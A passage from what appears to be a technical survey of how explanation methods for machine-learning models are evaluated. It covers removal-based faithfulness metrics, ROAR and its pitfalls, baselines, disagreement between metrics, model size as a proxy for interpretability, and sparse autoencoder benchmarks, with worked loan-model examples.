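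An insertion curve starts with every feature removed and restores them in order of importance, so a larger area is better. The correct order gives outputs of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 and an area of 0.6, while the reversed order gives 0.4. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.2 for the correct order and −0.2 for the reversed one. For a simple weighted sum like this, the insertion curve mirrors the deletion curve and adds no information, but the two may not mirror each other when features interact.

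Images have too many pixels to remove one at a time, so one common version of the test replaces 9-by-9-pixel squares with random values and averages the drop in the model's score over all the steps.

### Scoring a set of features, or the numbers themselves

Some explanations name a few important features without ranking them. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two metrics for these explanations in 2020. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score after removing the named features, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after removing all other features, and lower is better, despite the name.

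If an explanation of the weighted sum lists x₁ and x₂, removing them leaves an output of 0.2, so comprehensiveness is 0.8. Keeping only those two gives an output of 0.8, so sufficiency is 0.2. An explanation that lists x₂ and x₃ scores 0.5 for each, which is worse on both metrics. To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues also averaged each metric over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in a text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies both metrics to six large language models, removing or keeping parts of a prompt and measuring the effect on a fixed response.

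All of these metrics ignore the size of the importance scores. Attributions of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (5, 3, 2) rank the features identically, so they have the same deletion curve. Infidelity distinguishes them because it treats the scores as predictions of how much the output will change when the input is changed, and averages the squared errors of those predictions. If removing each feature on its own lowers the output by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively, the first attribution has an infidelity of 0 over these three changes. The second predicts drops ten times too large and has an infidelity of 10.26.

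Faithfulness correlation is less strict. It removes random feature sets of a fixed size and checks whether sets with larger total scores cause larger drops. Both attributions get a perfect score of 1.

### Stability under small input changes

Stability metrics measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. To calculate average sensitivity, an evaluator makes many slightly altered copies of an input, explains each one, and averages the distance from the original explanation. Maximum sensitivity is the largest of these distances. The local Lipschitz estimate divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. In checks that randomise the model's weights, by contrast, the explanation should change.

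For the weighted sum, the gradient is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) at every input, so a gradient explanation is perfectly stable. But suppose a model returns the larger of two inputs. Its gradient is (1, 0) at (0.51, 0.49) and (0, 1) at (0.49, 0.51). The explanation changes completely after a small change in the inputs, yet it correctly describes how the model responds at both points. An explanation of (0.5, 0.5) everywhere would be perfectly stable but wrong at both points.

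Stability is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness, though it matters for other reasons. Two applicants with nearly identical records will reasonably complain if a bank gives them unrelated reasons for a refusal.

The stability of an explanation method also depends on the model. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study of medical images in which the XRAI method gave the most repeatable heatmaps on one network but performed differently on another. A bank should therefore measure stability on the model it uses rather than rely on a published figure for the method.

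### When features can replace each other

The removal test can go wrong even on the loan model, A ∧ (B ∨ C). Applicant 2 has a high income (A), a clean record (B) and a guarantor (C), and lives in the postcode (D).

Setting features to 0 one at a time gives both the record and the guarantor an importance of zero, the same as the postcode, even though the applicant needs at least one of them.

Removing features cumulatively solves only part of the problem:

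| Ranking | Deletion outputs | Deletion area (low is better) | Insertion outputs | Insertion area (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 |
| A, B, D, C | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 |
| A, D, B, C | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 |
| B, C, A, D | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 |
| D, B, C, A | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.125 |

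Once income is removed, the model refuses the loan regardless of the other inputs. Every ranking that starts with income therefore gets the best possible deletion area, even one that puts the postcode second. The insertion curve penalises that mistake. But as long as income and the clean record come first, neither curve penalises ranking the postcode above the guarantor, even though the guarantor, unlike the postcode, could have secured this loan without the clean record.

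Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also fail to detect an omission. An explanation that names only income scores 1 on both, which is the best possible comprehensiveness but the worst possible sufficiency. An explanation that names income and the record gets the best possible score on both, even though it omits the guarantor.

Testing all sixteen combinations would reveal the substitution, but testing every combination is impractical when there are many features. Sampling random sets helps, but they may rarely contain both members of an important pair.

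### When removal creates a strange input

Removal can also change a network's output simply because the altered input looks strange, even if the missing parts were unimportant.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy can fall because altered pictures are unlike those a network was trained on. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on pictures damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was still there, so most of the original drop came from the input being unfamiliar to the network.

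Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator computes an explanation for every picture in the training and test sets and replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. The evaluator then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measures its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A better explanation should cause a larger drop in accuracy. Hooker and colleagues repeated this for several shares of removed pixels and trained five networks each time, because training results vary. They tested 18 versions of explanation methods on three collections of photographs, which required 540 altered datasets.

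They first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features had been removed, then fell.

On photographs, the basic methods tested, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random ranking. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly did better. Both compute importance for many noisy copies of a picture. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared results, while VarGrad takes their variance.

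### The retrained model is a different model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR does not test the network that produced the explanations. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the removed pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information. In the second case, they expect accuracy to drop suddenly once the last copy of the information is removed.

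This argument fails when the data contain evidence that the original network ignored. In the T and L problem from XAI-TRIS, for example, a faithful heatmap for a network that checks only for the T marks only the T's corner. After that corner is removed, a new network can learn to check for the L and be just as accurate, so the faithful heatmap scores badly. A heatmap that marked both corners would score much better, although half of it would be wrong about the original network. ROAR is better suited to finding which pixels carry information about the label than which pixels a particular network uses.

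Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove a similar point with two random bits and a label equal to the first bit. Suppose an explanation names whichever bit a model relies on. If that is the second bit, ROAR removes it, and a retrained model can still read the label from the first. If the explanation is replaced with one that always names the first bit, the retrained model can do no better than chance. The ROAR score therefore improves, even though the replacement contains no information about the model.

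The same thing happens with real heatmaps. Song and colleagues blurred heatmaps without using the picture or the network, so the blurring could not add information about the network. The blurred version still scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a later variant designed to remove some of ROAR's distortions. Many of the differences were small.

Blurring probably helps because it makes the removed area more compact. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left the retrained network 71% accurate, while removing one random rectangle of the same size left it only 28% accurate. Neither choice used any knowledge of the network. An evaluator should therefore compare a blurry heatmap with random blocks as well as random pixels, because the heatmap may beat random pixels only because of its shape.

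The shape of the removed region can also make a good explanation score badly. If a heatmap accurately outlines a bird, ROAR cuts a bird-shaped hole in the picture, and the retrained network may learn to recognise the hole. Accuracy then stays high, which makes the explanation look worse than it is.

### Training once on random gaps

Newer repairs change the model less. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) continues training a copy of the original model on inputs with random parts missing, so that such gaps are no longer unfamiliar inputs. It chooses the gaps without reference to any explanation, so their shape can't reveal the label as a bird-shaped hole would. The same copy works for every explanation method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each one.

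The test removes a random selection of the features that an explanation marks, but never a larger share of the input than was removed when training the copy. Suppose a picture has 1,000 pixels, the limit is 10%, and a heatmap marks 400 pixels. Removing half of the marked pixels would take out 200, so the test removes only 100.

To check whether the metric works, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from established methods and mixed in increasing amounts of random noise, from none to 100%. They assumed that more noise makes an explanation worse, so they knew the order the metric should recover. Removing the features marked by a noisier explanation should reduce accuracy less, so the correlation between the noise level and the drop in accuracy should be −1. The table gives results for two collections of small photographs, including results for heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses a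 network's late layers. R-Fidelity is an earlier metric that removes random selections of features but does no extra training.

| Photographs and explanation method | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
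| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the explanations in almost exactly the wrong order, with pure noise near the top. F-Fidelity did best but was still some way from perfect. When Zheng and colleagues kept the marked pixels and removed others, all four metrics recovered the correct order on the CIFAR-100 photographs. On sensor readings from boilers, the keeping test was the weaker one, with correlations ranging from 0.22 for plain removal to 0.86 for F-Fidelity, against an ideal of 1. Running both versions of the test takes little extra work and reduces the risk of relying on the weaker one.

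This is good evidence that F-Fidelity improves on plain removal and ROAR, but the task was fairly easy. Telling a heatmap from a noisier version of itself is simpler than ranking two different methods whose heatmaps have different shapes. The known order also depends on the original explanation being good, since noise cannot make a bad one much worse. And the copy of the model is still a different model, although the evaluator can check how often it agrees with the original on complete inputs. FunnyBirds avoided this last problem by training the original network on birds with missing parts, but only someone who controls the training can do that.

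### Choosing the replacement value

Every removal test needs a value that stands for "missing", often called the baseline, and changing it can change which explanation scores best. In the weighted sum, setting inputs to 0 makes x₁ the most important feature. Suppose the evaluator instead replaces each input with its average over many cases, and the averages are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. Removing x₁ now lowers the output by only 0.05, while removing x₂ lowers it by 0.24 and removing x₃ by 0.10. The best order becomes x₂, x₃, x₁, with a deletion area of 0.74, compared with 0.82 for the order that was correct with zeros.

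Both baselines are valid. Using zeros shows how much each input contributes compared with nothing, while using averages shows what sets this case apart from a typical one.

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) chose baselines by experiment for models that read scanned documents using the text, its position on the page and the page image. They removed random parts of the input with several candidate baselines and chose the ones that harmed the model's performance least. They reasoned that since every candidate removes information, any extra harm probably comes from strange inputs. For one model, they chose an average image for the picture, zeros for position and the model's mask token for text. The reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because a baseline can also do little harm by failing to remove the information. For example, a grey patch over a word still shows how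 long the word was.

In other cases, the purpose of the explanation can determine which comparison to use. US lenders must tell people the principal reasons for refusing them credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, such as one at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues for a reference close to the passing score, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval. The official interpretation of the lending rules gives a similar example, a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

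### How much the metrics disagree

Even with the baseline fixed, metrics can name different winners. The same paper constructs a model with four inputs, all 1, and an output of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. It then scores three attributions, using the top two features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

| Attribution | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
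|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features on their own produce an output of only 1 out of 20. The rankings differ because the metrics measure different things and the features interact strongly, not because any metric is in error.

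In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues found similar conflicts on real heatmaps, using reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that they showed several popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly, and that the method ranked highest by one metric is often ranked lowest by another. Some results also depended heavily on settings that the metrics' inventors had not documented.

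MetaQuantus (2023) checks whether a metric's scores stay stable under minor disturbances and change under severe ones, though a metric can pass this check and still measure the wrong thing. The M4 benchmark (2023), cited in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025), compares the faithfulness of feature attribution methods across several metrics, kinds of data and models, because a ranking based on one metric, one kind of data and one model may not hold for others.

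*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 explanation methods on 20 metrics, across 7,560 combinations of settings. Here are the ranks of four methods on pictures, where 1 is best and 17 is worst. IROF is another metric that removes parts of a picture step by step.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | IROF | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
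| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| LRP Attention | 4 | 6 | 16 | 1 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 12 | 10 |

A researcher would recommend LRP Attention if they used only ROAD but reject it if they used only IROF. The metrics disagreed more about some methods than others. For four methods, including occlusion and DeepLIFT, the metrics' ranks were significantly closer together than random ranks in only about 27% of cases. For Expected Gradients and two other methods, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases. The stability metrics also conflicted. Integrated Gradients ranked first on maximum sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate, but between 11th and 13th on the other four.

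The rankings were fairly consistent across datasets and networks of the same kind, but not across kinds of data. For example, LIME was among the least faithful methods on images but among the most faithful on three-dimensional point clouds.

DocXEval, from October 2026, covers 13 methods, 17 metrics, eight datasets and four models, and found more agreement among metrics. Five faithfulness metrics, including sufficiency and faithfulness correlation, correlated strongly with one another, and a sixth correlated with them at around 0.5 to 0.65. Two others barely distinguished between methods. Monotonicity requires every step of a removal curve to move in the right direction, so a little noise is enough to fail it, and nearly everything scored zero. Infidelity, in a version that adds random noise to the input, gave almost every method nearly the same score.

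Saifullah and colleagues conclude that occlusion was the most faithful method overall. That may be right, but occlusion had an advantage because it replaced parts of the input with the same baseline that the removal metrics used. The shared baseline may also explain some of the agreement among the five metrics. Repeating the tests with a different baseline would show how much of occlusion's lead remains.

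The choice of explanation method has practical consequences. On one collection of scanned documents, results from an attention-based method suggested that up to 80% of the most important features were in the page image, while results from Integrated Gradients suggested that the same model relied mostly on the text. A developer deciding whether to improve the scans or the text recognition would reach opposite conclusions depending on the method.

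### Reporting a ranking that depends on the test

If one explanation method ranks above another under several baselines and several kinds of metric, that is reasonable evidence that it describes the model better in the respects those metrics measure. When the ranking reverses from one test to another, each result is evidence only about the test that produced it. Many metrics are available, so someone who tries enough of them has a good chance of finding one that favours their preferred method.

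The safest course is to choose the metric before seeing the results, based on how people will use the explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes a refused applicant with a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit, which together add 4 to the model's risk score but nothing separately. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. A Shapley calculation splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the recent applications. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. A test that changes one factor at a time is therefore better if the notice is meant to help people find errors in their records. That test would fail for someone like Applicant 2, so the bank should also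 test changes to pairs of factors.

Researchers often favour their own metrics in published work. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that its explanation method did slightly worse than others on insertion but better on metrics proposed in the same paper. It attributes the poor insertion result to dense heatmaps, in which a little noise can change how the words are ranked. The paper reports both results, so readers can judge that reason for themselves.

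Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods separately on each metric and reporting the mean, median and standard deviation of the ranks. The standard deviation is essential because a mean can hide disagreement between metrics. LRP Attention's mean faithfulness rank on pictures was about 7.5 out of 17, which looks ordinary but combines three first places with three ranks of 16 or 17. Averages also give extra weight to any approach that has many similar metrics. Five closely related metrics can outweigh a single metric that measures something different, so it makes sense to average within each family first.

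*Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) follows this scheme and summarises the ranks separately for faithfulness, robustness, complexity and plausibility. It favours methods that do well on both faithfulness and plausibility. The separate summaries are useful, but this preference could lead researchers to pass over a faithful heatmap that exposed a flaw in the model, like the one that marked the source tag on the horse pictures.

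Saifullah and colleagues add significance tests, which changed the picture considerably. On several metrics, methods with very different average ranks were statistically indistinguishable.

Others can repeat or challenge a removal test only if the report states the baseline, the size of the pieces removed, the number removed at each step, and whether the model was trained further. The report should also give the score of a random ranking, since the areas mean little without one. For a bank comparing two methods, a useful result might read: "Method P beat method Q on deletion, whether the baseline was zeros or average applicants, but lost on insertion with average applicants. Both methods beat random rankings on every test." This result supports using P to find the factors whose removal would change a decision, but not to find a small set of factors that would be enough for approval.

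## Using model size as a measure of interpretability

An explanation can pass every removal test and still be too long for anyone to read, so researchers also measure size. Size is the easiest functional metric to compute, because an evaluator can count the conditions in a rule list without running the model. If the model is itself a short rule list or a small tree, people can read it directly, and researchers often use its size as a proxy for its interpretability.

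Researchers measure the size of an explanation differently depending on its format. An online catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule for rule sets, and the depth and number of nodes and leaves for trees. Evaluators count the features that score above some threshold for feature attributions, and the words for written explanations. They usually count the nonzero weights for linear models, and the features that have to change for counterfactuals. File size in bytes works for any format, assuming that simpler explanations compress better.

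Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, proposed counting the operations needed to compute a model's output for one input. In their example, a decision tree takes three operations per split plus two at the end, so an input that passes through five splits takes 17 operations and one that passes through ten takes 32. By this count, a tree for the loan model takes 5 operations for someone with a low income, whom it refuses after one split, and 11 for someone with a high income and a poor record. The same model can therefore have different counts for different applicants.

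### The argument from working memory

The usual argument for these counts is that people can hold only a few items in mind at once, so they understand a smaller model better. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) cite the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that the limit is about seven items.

Miller's claim supports counting conditions less than it seems to, because an item can be a chunk of any size. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember one by one but easy as CIA, FBI and NSA. A loan officer may likewise treat several familiar conditions as one idea. People with a rule list in front of them also don't have to memorise it, since they can look for the rule that applies and ignore the rest.

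The argument also treats understanding as one thing. Someone might work out a model's answer quickly, work it out correctly, notice when the model is wrong, or simply find its rules convincing. Size could affect each of these differently, so experiments have to measure them separately.

Small models can also be bad. "Refuse everyone" has no conditions, but it agrees with the loan model on only ten of the sixteen possible applicants. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* points out that algorithms that equate comprehensibility with low complexity can produce oversimplified models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy alongside size, or fidelity if the small model approximates a larger one.

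### One function, many sizes

Here are six ways to write the loan model, with A for a high income, B for a clean record and C for a guarantor:

| Format | The loan model in that format | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | A ∧ (B ∨ C) | 3 conditions |
| Approval rules | Approve if A and B; approve if A and C; otherwise refuse | 2 rules, 4 conditions |
| Refusal rules | Refuse if not A; refuse if neither B nor C; otherwise approve | 2 rules, 3 conditions |
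| Tree | Check income, then record, then guarantor | 3 splits, 4 leaves |
| Points | 2 points for A, 1 for B, 1 for C; approve at 3 or more | 3 nonzero weights, 1 threshold |
| Truth table | Every combination of the four inputs | 16 rows |

All six make the same decision about every applicant, so size depends on how the model is written. Size can vary even within one format. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) defines the size of a rule set as the total number of conditions plus one for the default decision. By this definition, the approval rules have size 5 and the refusal rules have size 4.

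The smaller version is not always more useful. A refused applicant can read the reason directly from the refusal rules, while someone planning an application may prefer the approval rules, which list two complete ways to qualify.

### Why counts for different model types are not comparable

Conditions, splits and weights require different kinds of work, so three of one are not equivalent to three of another. Checking whether an applicant has a guarantor takes a glance, while using a weight means multiplying and adding.

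Converting all models to the same format also distorts comparisons of their size. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) notes that a tree of depth L can be converted into a set of at most 2^(L−1) rules of length L, but that a tree of the same depth cannot express every such rule set. Suppose a lender approves anyone with A and B, or with C and D. A rule set needs two rules with four conditions in total. The smallest tree needs six splits, because it must check C and D twice, once for people without A and again for people who have A but lack B. Adding a third pair of conditions adds one rule, but the smallest tree grows to 14 splits.

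Turning trees into rules can make the trees look too large. The loan tree has three splits, but its four paths contain nine conditions in total (1, 2, 3 and 3) because every path repeats the income check. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) measures size by multiplying the number of rules by the average number of conditions per rule. Its own method averages 10.40 rules with 2.28 conditions each, for a size of 23.71, compared with 228.56 for CART and 1,068.55 for C4.5, two standard tree-learning algorithms. Repeated conditions may account for part of that gap. The new method's rules are also fuzzy, meaning that a condition such as "income is high" can be partly true, so applying a rule takes more than checking whether each condition is met.

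Counting a model's parts can also leave out most of the model. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares methods for replacing a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with something simpler. One method, GUIDE, often produced a tree with no splits. This tree would rank as the simplest possible if size were measured by the number of splits, but its only node contained a regression model for the entire dataset.

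### Speed and accuracy

Huysmans and colleagues ran one of the first experiments on model size, described in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), giving inexperienced users decision tables, trees and rules. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim report that larger models led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers, although the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. They add that Huysmans and colleagues did not say whether participants knew anything about the subject of the models, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the difficulty. Lage and colleagues report that format also mattered, as users preferred decision tables and were more accurate with them.

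Lage and colleagues studied which kinds of complexity make rule sets harder for people to use. They wrote rule sets by hand about aliens' food preferences, with a parallel version about alien medicines, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants worked out a recommendation from the rules, checked a recommendation against them, or decided whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed. The team recruited 900 people and analysed results from 367, excluding most of the others because they failed the practice questions.

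The table shows how much longer correct answers took, on average, for each addition to a rule set:

| Addition | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each line's output | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

A concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, like "clean record or guarantor". Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9. The effect of concepts was statistically significant in both versions of the experiment, the effects of length in only one, and the effect of repetition in neither.

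The researchers also compared rule sets that named each concept and defined it on a separate line to ones that spelled it out every time. They expected names to help, but people answered 13 seconds faster on medicines and 8 seconds faster on recipes when the rules spelled the concepts out. If a bank defined "backed" as "has a clean record or a guarantor", its approval rule would be shorter, but a new reader might take longer to use it. Names could still help a loan officer who uses the same rules every day, since the participants saw new rules in each question.

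None of these additions significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues suggest this is because they told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so any difficulty appeared as extra time. The practice questions had also screened out many of the people most likely to make mistakes. The type of question affected response time more than length did. In the experiment on rule-set size, deciding whether a changed fact would change the answer took 14 to 21 seconds longer than working out a recommendation, which is more time than eight extra lines added.

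Slack and colleagues tested their operation count on 1,000 people and analysed the answers of 930. Each participant used worksheets to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a small neural network. They calculated each model's yes-or-no output for one input, then worked out the output after a small change to that input. Random guessing would give the right answer half the time on both types of question.

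| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees. They consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which needed more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on one network. No tree or regression in the study needed that many operations, so the failures could be due to the number of operations or to something else about neural networks.

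The operation count is therefore a reasonable guide to how long someone needs to work through a model by hand. This is a modest result, because participants carried out many of the counted operations when they filled in the worksheets. Completing a worksheet correctly also requires little understanding of the model. The question about the changed input tests understanding better, because participants spent much less time on it and so probably didn't repeat the whole calculation.

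### Making decisions with a small model

Few people use a model just to calculate its output by hand. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people make better decisions with a small model whose weights they can see. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. In the first three, the model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its inputs and prediction. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all the flats, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

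People guessed the model's prediction best when they could see the workings of a model with two features. They did worst when they could see the workings of a model with eight, worse than when the workings were hidden. This fits the argument from working memory. But people followed the predictions of the small, visible model no more closely than those of the large, hidden one. For ordinary flats, they would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's predictions.

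The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the flat far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, and the number of features made little difference. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated each price themselves before seeing the model. In the fourth, which used only the two-feature model, visible weights again made people worse at correcting mistakes unless a message warned them that the flat had an unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the flat. Their experiments covered only one kind of model and one task. Participants with the two-feature model could also see six features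 that it ignored, which may have made it seem too crude to follow. Even so, the results are good evidence that a model can be easy to predict without its mistakes being easy to correct.

### When people prefer longer explanations

Experiments that ask people for their opinions give less support to small models. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Allahyari and Lavesson showed 100 students pairs of models and asked which was more understandable. The students preferred larger models for a dataset about labour agreements, which they were expected to know something about, and smaller models for a dataset about contact lenses, which they were not expected to know about. Extra conditions may reassure people who can relate them to what they already know. In a 1993 study, Kononenko found that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations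 that gave a weight to every attribute.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested plausibility directly by collecting 1,002 judgments of which rule in a pair was more plausible. They generated 158 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter rule that applied to a similar number of cases. One pair about edible mushrooms compared a rule with a single condition about smell with one that had four conditions, including gill size and spore colour. The researchers measured the link between length and preference with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when people favour longer rules.

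| Subject of the rules | Kendall's τ | τ after checking that people understood "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 | – |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | −0.01 | – |
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Only the results for cities and mushrooms differed significantly from zero in the first round. The researchers suspected that some people misread "and", for example by taking "European capitals and Olympic host cities" to cover every city in either group, so that each added condition seemed to widen the rule. The researchers repeated the test on those two topics with people who had passed questions about "and". The preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, though the mushroom result is based on only ten pairs of rules.

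Another experiment suggests a different reason why people might prefer longer rules. When participants saw how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered, they preferred the rule with the higher success rate (τ = 0.24), and the number of films had no significant effect. Longer rules tend to cover fewer cases but fit them more closely, so judging rules by their success rate would favour longer ones even when little evidence supports them.

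*How Simple Can It Get?* (August 2026) shows why comprehension and preference need to be measured separately. It compares a formula for loan and fraud decisions with three simplified versions, two based on points and one called a directional rule. For all four, between 92% and 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. People found the simplified versions easier, but their preferences depended on their profession. Finance and risk specialists chose the directional rule in 57% of assessments and a points version in 29%, while AI researchers chose a points version in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. A bank that tested its explanations only on its own data scientists could easily choose the wrong format for its loan officers.

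Together, the experiments support using size to compare versions of one kind of model, written in the same format, when people need to work out the model's answers quickly. They give much weaker support for using size to predict accuracy, and they do not show that smaller models are more convincing or make mistakes easier to catch.

### Sparse autoencoders

Size is also a standard proxy for the quality of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the tools that break a language model's activations into many separate features. Only a few features are active at once, and researchers hope that each will correspond to one concept, such as a profession. In its basic form, training minimises

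‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where x is the original activation, x̂ is the version rebuilt from the features, and h is the list of feature values. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The usual measure of size is L0, the number of features active at once.

Researchers often measure an SAE's fidelity by putting the rebuilt activations back into the language model and checking how well it still predicts text:

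loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the model's normal prediction error, H* is its error with the rebuilt activations, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace the activations. If these are 2, 2.4 and 10, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss. In most papers on new kinds of SAE, the main goal has been to show better fidelity at the same L0.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAEBench* why this can mislead. An SAE with unlimited features could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, yet reveal nothing useful about the model. The loan model's truth table has the same weakness. Exactly one of its sixteen rows applies to each applicant and always gives the right decision, but a reader has to compare rows to discover that the postcode has no effect.

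A milder version of the problem, called feature absorption, occurs in real SAEs. Every pig is a mammal, so accurate "pig" and "mammal" features would both be active for a pig. The SAE can instead learn "pig" and "mammal except pigs", so that only one is active. This lowers L0, but anyone who labels the second feature "mammal" will be wrong about pigs.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and scored them on eight metrics. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka type, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, had slightly worse fidelity at a given L0 than its main rivals. But in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features, it did best on five of the eight metrics, including absorption and RAVEL. RAVEL tests whether changing features can alter one fact without disturbing related ones, such as changing Paris's country to Japan while leaving its language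 as French.

No single L0 was best for everything. Having fewer active features often made individual features easier to interpret, while having more of them improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. The team recommends an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. Increasing the total number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction and the interpretability scores that a language model gave, but for most types of SAE it made concepts harder to isolate.

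Some of the metrics that SAEBench compared with sparsity have since turned out to be poor proxies too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of them. Chanin had helped create SAEBench. One metric, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender. It measures how much of the confusion disappears when researchers switch off the SAE features linked to the unwanted concept. Another, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), tests whether switching off the features for one category harms only the classifier for that category.

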